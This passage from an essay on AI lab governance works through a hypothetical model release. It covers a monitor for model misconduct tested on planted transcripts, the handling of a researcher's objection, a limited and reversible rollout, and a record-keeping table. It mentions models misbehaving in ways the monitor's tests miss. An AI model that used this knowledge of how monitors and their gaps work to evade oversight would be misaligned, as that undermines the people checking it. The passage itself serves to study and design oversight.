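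For a lab that has grown quickly and sold shares, procedures seem a better starting point than relying on curious, committed people. Such people are valuable, but a board cannot easily tell whether the lab still has them. It can find out whether anyone investigated an odd signal within a week. The procedures should leave room for the judgment that rules cannot replace, mainly by ensuring that someone who raises a problem gets an answer.

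### Working through a release decision

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model on March 1. The release decision is procedural in Wilson's scheme, as the earlier table of safety tasks shows. In Ouchi's scheme it belongs in the clan cell, because the lab's board can't observe the outcome or prescribe steps that would ensure a good one.

Some of the lab's work is easier to control. Engineers know a lot about protecting the model's weights, so the board can require specific steps and have someone inspect them. The lab can also measure how well its monitor, a program that looks for misconduct by the model, detects known examples. People must still judge whether to accept dangers that the tests may have missed.

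Before testing begins, the lab writes down that the monitor must catch at least 95% of planted transcripts of misconduct. An outside evaluator writes the transcripts so that the lab's engineers cannot adjust the monitor to fit them. The monitor catches 180 of 200, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 85% to 93%). The lab postpones the release while its engineers fix the gap. The monitor then catches 196 of 200 new transcripts, or 98% (about 95% to 99%), and the lab moves the release to March 22. The three-week delay is evidence that the procedure changed a decision.

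A researcher then objects that all the transcripts came from older models, and that the new one may misbehave in ways those transcripts don't show. The available tests cannot settle this. Barkett and colleagues recommend that labs answer safety objections in writing and pass the objections to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. The executive responsible for the release might reply by limiting it to 500 customers for the first month. During that month, the lab would review a random sample of the model's work and be able to withdraw access within an hour. If the researcher finds this inadequate, the objection goes to the board's safety committee.

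A limited release is a suitable response to this objection because the lab can reverse it. If the lab published the weights instead, it could never recall them, so the researcher's doubt would be a much stronger reason to wait.

The table shows what the lab would keep at each stage. It builds on Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

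| Stage | What the lab records | Who can object | What an outsider can check | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Pass marks and the name of the person who will decide | Safety staff and the evaluator | A dated copy of the pass marks | Someone loosens a pass mark after seeing the results |
| Testing | Every result, including failed attempts | Anyone who ran or reviewed a test | A sample of tests, by running them again | Results are missing, or the evaluator cannot reproduce them |
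| Challenge | Each objection and the written answer | Any employee, anonymously if they prefer | Whether each answer came before the decision | The lab releases the model with an objection unanswered, or punishes the objector |
| Decision | The reasons, and what would lead the lab to withdraw the model | The board's safety committee | Whether the reasons match the test results | Nobody can name the person who decided |
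| After release | Incidents, and how long the lab took to understand each one | Staff, customers and the evaluator | A random sample of logs | A condition for withdrawal occurs and the lab does nothing |

Every failure in the last column can happen without anyone getting hurt, so the board can look for them without waiting for an accident. If harm follows a decision that passed every check, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the executive by whether the record shows that people disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings. An executive who expects blame for any bad outcome, however careful the decision, has less reason to write down doubts.

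The executive should receive no bonus for meeting the March 1 date, and the researcher's next promotion should not depend on the executive. Otherwise the researcher may never write the objection, though neither step ensures that the decision is correct.

The board can also track how often reviews lead to changes over several releases. Suppose about 30% of releases would give an attentive reviewer good reason to change something. The chance of ten in a row with no changes would then be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A lab with such a record may be exceptionally careful before reviews begin, or its reviewers may have stopped looking. The board could test the reviewers by having the evaluator plant a serious error in the next set of test results.
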